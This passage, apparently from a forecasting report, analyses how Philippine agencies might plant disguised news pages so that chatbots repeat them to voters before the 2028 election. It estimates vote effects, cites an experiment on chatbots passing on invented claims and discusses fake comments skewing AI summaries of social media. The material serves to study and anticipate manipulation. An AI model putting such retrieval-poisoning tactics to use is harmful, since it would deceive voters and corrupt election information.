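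Firms may not keep the savings for long, either. In the first campaign, a strategist paid a lump sum could bill for "digital support workers" and keep up to 175,500 pesos. By the next campaign, a rival could offer the same comments for less, or a relative of the client could produce them on a phone. Firms that sell mainly comments would then have little left to charge for, while those that also supply influencers or a news site could include the comments for free.

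### Votes from planted answers in one city

Suppose a candidate for mayor in a city of 100,000 voters hires an agency to plant articles for chatbots to find. The number of votes he gains is roughly the number of voters who get an AI answer about the race, multiplied by the share of their questions that fall in a data void, the share of those answers that repeat the planted material, and the share of readers who change their vote because of it.

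| Factor | Low case | High case | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who get an AI answer about the race | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| Questions that fall in a data void | 20% | 80% | 4 |
| Answers that repeat planted material | 22% | 56% | 2.5 |
| Readers who change their vote | 0.2% | 10% | 50 |
| **Votes gained** | **Less than 1** | **About 900** | |

Only some of these numbers are based on evidence. The 1 per cent is the lower reading of the British figure for people who asked a chatbot whom to vote for. The 20 per cent allows for growth by 2028 and for AI summaries in search results. Both figures for repeated material come from the Abu Dhabi experiment, where 22 per cent of all answers passed on an invented claim without a warning and 56 per cent picked up a page on a long-established site. The data-void figures are guesses, because nobody has counted how many questions about a Philippine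 city race lack good sources. The range for the effect of planted pages on votes is wide because nobody has measured it.

The result depends most on the effect on voters' choices. In the high case, the gain is about 900 votes. Reducing only that effect to its low value cuts the gain to 18 votes. Doing the same with only the share of voters who get an AI answer cuts it to 45, and with only the share of answers that repeat the material, to about 350.

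The agency has the most control over whether chatbots repeat its pages, but that factor makes the least difference. Doubling its success rate would at best double an effect that may be close to zero. The share of voters who use AI answers is the factor most likely to grow before 2028.

A middling guess of 5 per cent, 50 per cent, 30 per cent and 2 per cent gives 15 votes. The work could still tempt a candidate in a close race. In the high case of 900 votes, the experiment's cost of about 60,000 pesos would be about 67 pesos a vote. If all 900 voters came from his main rival, the margin would move by 1,800.

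### Reasons to expect only a small shift

Social media feeds still reach far more Filipinos than chatbots. In May 2025, a single AI image of Duterte's face, supposedly made of shells by an admirer, drew 290,000 likes and 15,600 comments on Facebook, according to PressOne.PH. Gaw and colleagues describe covert campaigning as an addition to vote buying, which reaches voters who never use a chatbot. A candidate who can afford only one would probably do better to hire a local vlogger than a GEO firm.

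When a voter asks a chatbot about a rumour from TikTok, a planted page can supply the confirmation, so it doesn't have to compete with the feed. An agency that already spends heavily on Facebook advertisements could add such articles for almost nothing, which gives it a good reason to try. A vlogger with no website has less reason to do so.

Clients also like results that everyone can see. A trending hashtag can get into the newspapers, but a chatbot's answer has no public count of readers or likes. Agencies could sell clients a visibility report instead, based on the kind of audit American campaigns already use.

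Philippine politicians are used to paying for private opinion surveys. One consultant told Gaw and colleagues that a subscription to standard surveys cost 3 to 5 million pesos and a custom national survey cost 7 to 10 million. According to Reuters, InfinitUs sent the Chinese embassy progress reports, and said in one that its "army" had spread a video about the drawbacks of an American missile system. Senator Tolentino alleged that the firm reported monthly and claimed to have reached about 50,000 people (Manila Bulletin). If the embassy accepted such reports as evidence of the firm's work, a governor might well accept a chart of ChatGPT's answers.

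A client could check an agency's chart by asking the chatbot on his own phone. That would help the agency make its first sale, but might cause trouble when the next answer was different.

Chatbots' answers about well-covered candidates such as Sara Duterte are also hard to distort, except with new claims that nobody has checked yet. But most contests in May 2028 will be for local office, where many candidates have almost no written record.

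Fake comments would regain some of their value, and account operators some of their work, if chatbots began summarising what people say on social media and voters came to rely on those summaries. Meta's Muse Spark already cites Facebook and Instagram posts. DFRLab published a screenshot of a League of Filipino Students post on which every visible comment came from one of two influence operations. An AI system asked how the public had reacted to that post would have had little else to summarise. No investigation has caught anyone trying to influence summaries this way, and an AI company could guard against it by ignoring accounts with no friends or followers.

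These points suggest a modest trade in influencing AI answers by 2028, mostly in local races and mostly as an extra that agencies sell alongside advertising.

### What other forecasters expect

Published forecasts for 2028 mostly predict more disinformation. In VERA Files' *Disinformation to surge as warring political factions brace for 2028 presidential race* (2026), the political scientist Cleve Arguelles, who runs a polling firm, expects all the political machines to turn to it. The Sigla Research Center also warned that the tactics it saw in 2025 could shape the 2028 election, according to PressOne.PH. Arguelles is probably right, since every major camp has used covert campaigning before. But he doesn't say how much disinformation he expects, so his forecast would be hard to disprove.

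Security analysts are more concerned about foreign clients. Manila Bulletin's *Group warns of foreign-backed disinformation ahead of 2028 polls* (2026) quotes Dindo Manhit, head of the Stratbase Institute, a defence and security research group, as saying that influence operations begin long before the campaign season. If so, foreign clients have time to build up websites that rank well in search engines, unlike a candidate who hires an agency in February. Villamente's *China's Influence Operations Could Escalate Ahead of 2028 Elections, AFP Warns* (2026) reports that the armed forces also expect Chinese operations to intensify until 2028.

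The industry may follow a model reported in Taiwan, where the security bureau says Beijing uses content farms and AI-generated videos alongside troll networks and PR firms, according to Reuters' *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of elections* (2026). Content farms matter most for AI answers because they publish large numbers of web pages. Military and security bodies have an interest in stressing foreign threats, but the Chinese embassy's payments to InfinitUs show that their concern has a basis in the Philippines.

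Forecasts about AI have a mixed record. The people Daepp and colleagues interviewed had mostly expected deceptive deepfakes in 2024 but saw few. Technology reporter Nilesh Christopher told the researchers that "everybody thought deepfakes were going to have this scorched earth future", but that Indian campaigns mostly used AI for voter outreach and memes. Many Indian creators made the AI obvious, partly to avoid legal trouble and protect their reputations. The Philippine baby-politician videos fit this pattern, and the next campaign will probably produce many more.

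Predictions that AI would save labour have held up better. Musser and the 2023 forecast both expected language models to be cheaper than human writers for some campaigns, and two years later High Five used one in that way. Michel Andre del Rosario, of the Center for Information Resilience and Integrity Studies, told PressOne.PH that small operations can now do what once needed "a team of 50 people". His claim is plausible for pictures and text, but less so for accounts and influencers.

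In the United States, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders predicted that one party, probably the Republicans, would account for most of the AI use in the 2026 midterms (Schneier on Security, *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections*). Democratic groups have since built several of the tools for tracking chatbots' answers, so the Republican lead was smaller at least in that area. A similar gap looks unlikely in the Philippines, where High Five worked for Marcos and pages full of AI tributes supported the Dutertes.

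### Six predictions for May 2028

The probabilities below are rough judgements. Three of the deadlines fall after the vote because investigations take time.

| Prediction | Probability | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| By 31 December 2028, an AI company, platform or news organisation will name a Philippine marketing or PR firm that used generative AI to write posts or comments for the 2028 campaign. | 80% | Nobody publishes such a case by that date. |
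| The Reuters Institute's 2028 survey will find that under 20 per cent of Filipinos use chatbots for news each week. | 85% | The survey reports 20 per cent or more. |
| By election day, a Philippine agency will have openly offered political clients better AI answers, or journalists will have published a contract or quotation for such work. | 65% | Agency websites and published investigations contain no such offer by 8 May 2028. |
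| By 31 December 2028, a published test will show a major chatbot citing a disguised news page in an answer about a 2028 candidate. | 60% | Nobody publishes such a result by that date. |
| Tsek.ph's fact-checkers will find more AI fakes than cheapfakes during the campaign. | 75% | Their tally contains at least as many cheapfakes. |
| At least one operation exposed during 2028 will have employed ten or more people to run fake accounts. | 85% | Every operation exposed that year had fewer. |

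The prediction about fakes is the opposite of what Gonzales and Chua reported for 2025. Making a fake video has become much easier since then, and even in 2025 the AI presenter who endorsed Apollo Quiboloy came from Pippit, a commercial tool. Cheapfakes could still be the main kind of fake, because relabelling an old clip takes a minute and often works.

The survey prediction is based on two years in which weekly use stayed at 9 per cent. It would be wrong if the apps Filipinos already use added chatbots and respondents counted those answers as chatbot news. Account operators will probably still be working in 2028, in politicians' offices and for foreign clients. Their numbers may fall a good deal and the last prediction would still be right.

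The fourth prediction would be more likely to come true if it were only about what chatbots do. They already cite Pravda sites and Israel's network of front websites, and would probably cite a disguised Philippine news page if someone asked about the right town. But the prediction also requires someone to run the test and trace the page's owner, and groups in Manila that do this kind of work have lost much of their funding.
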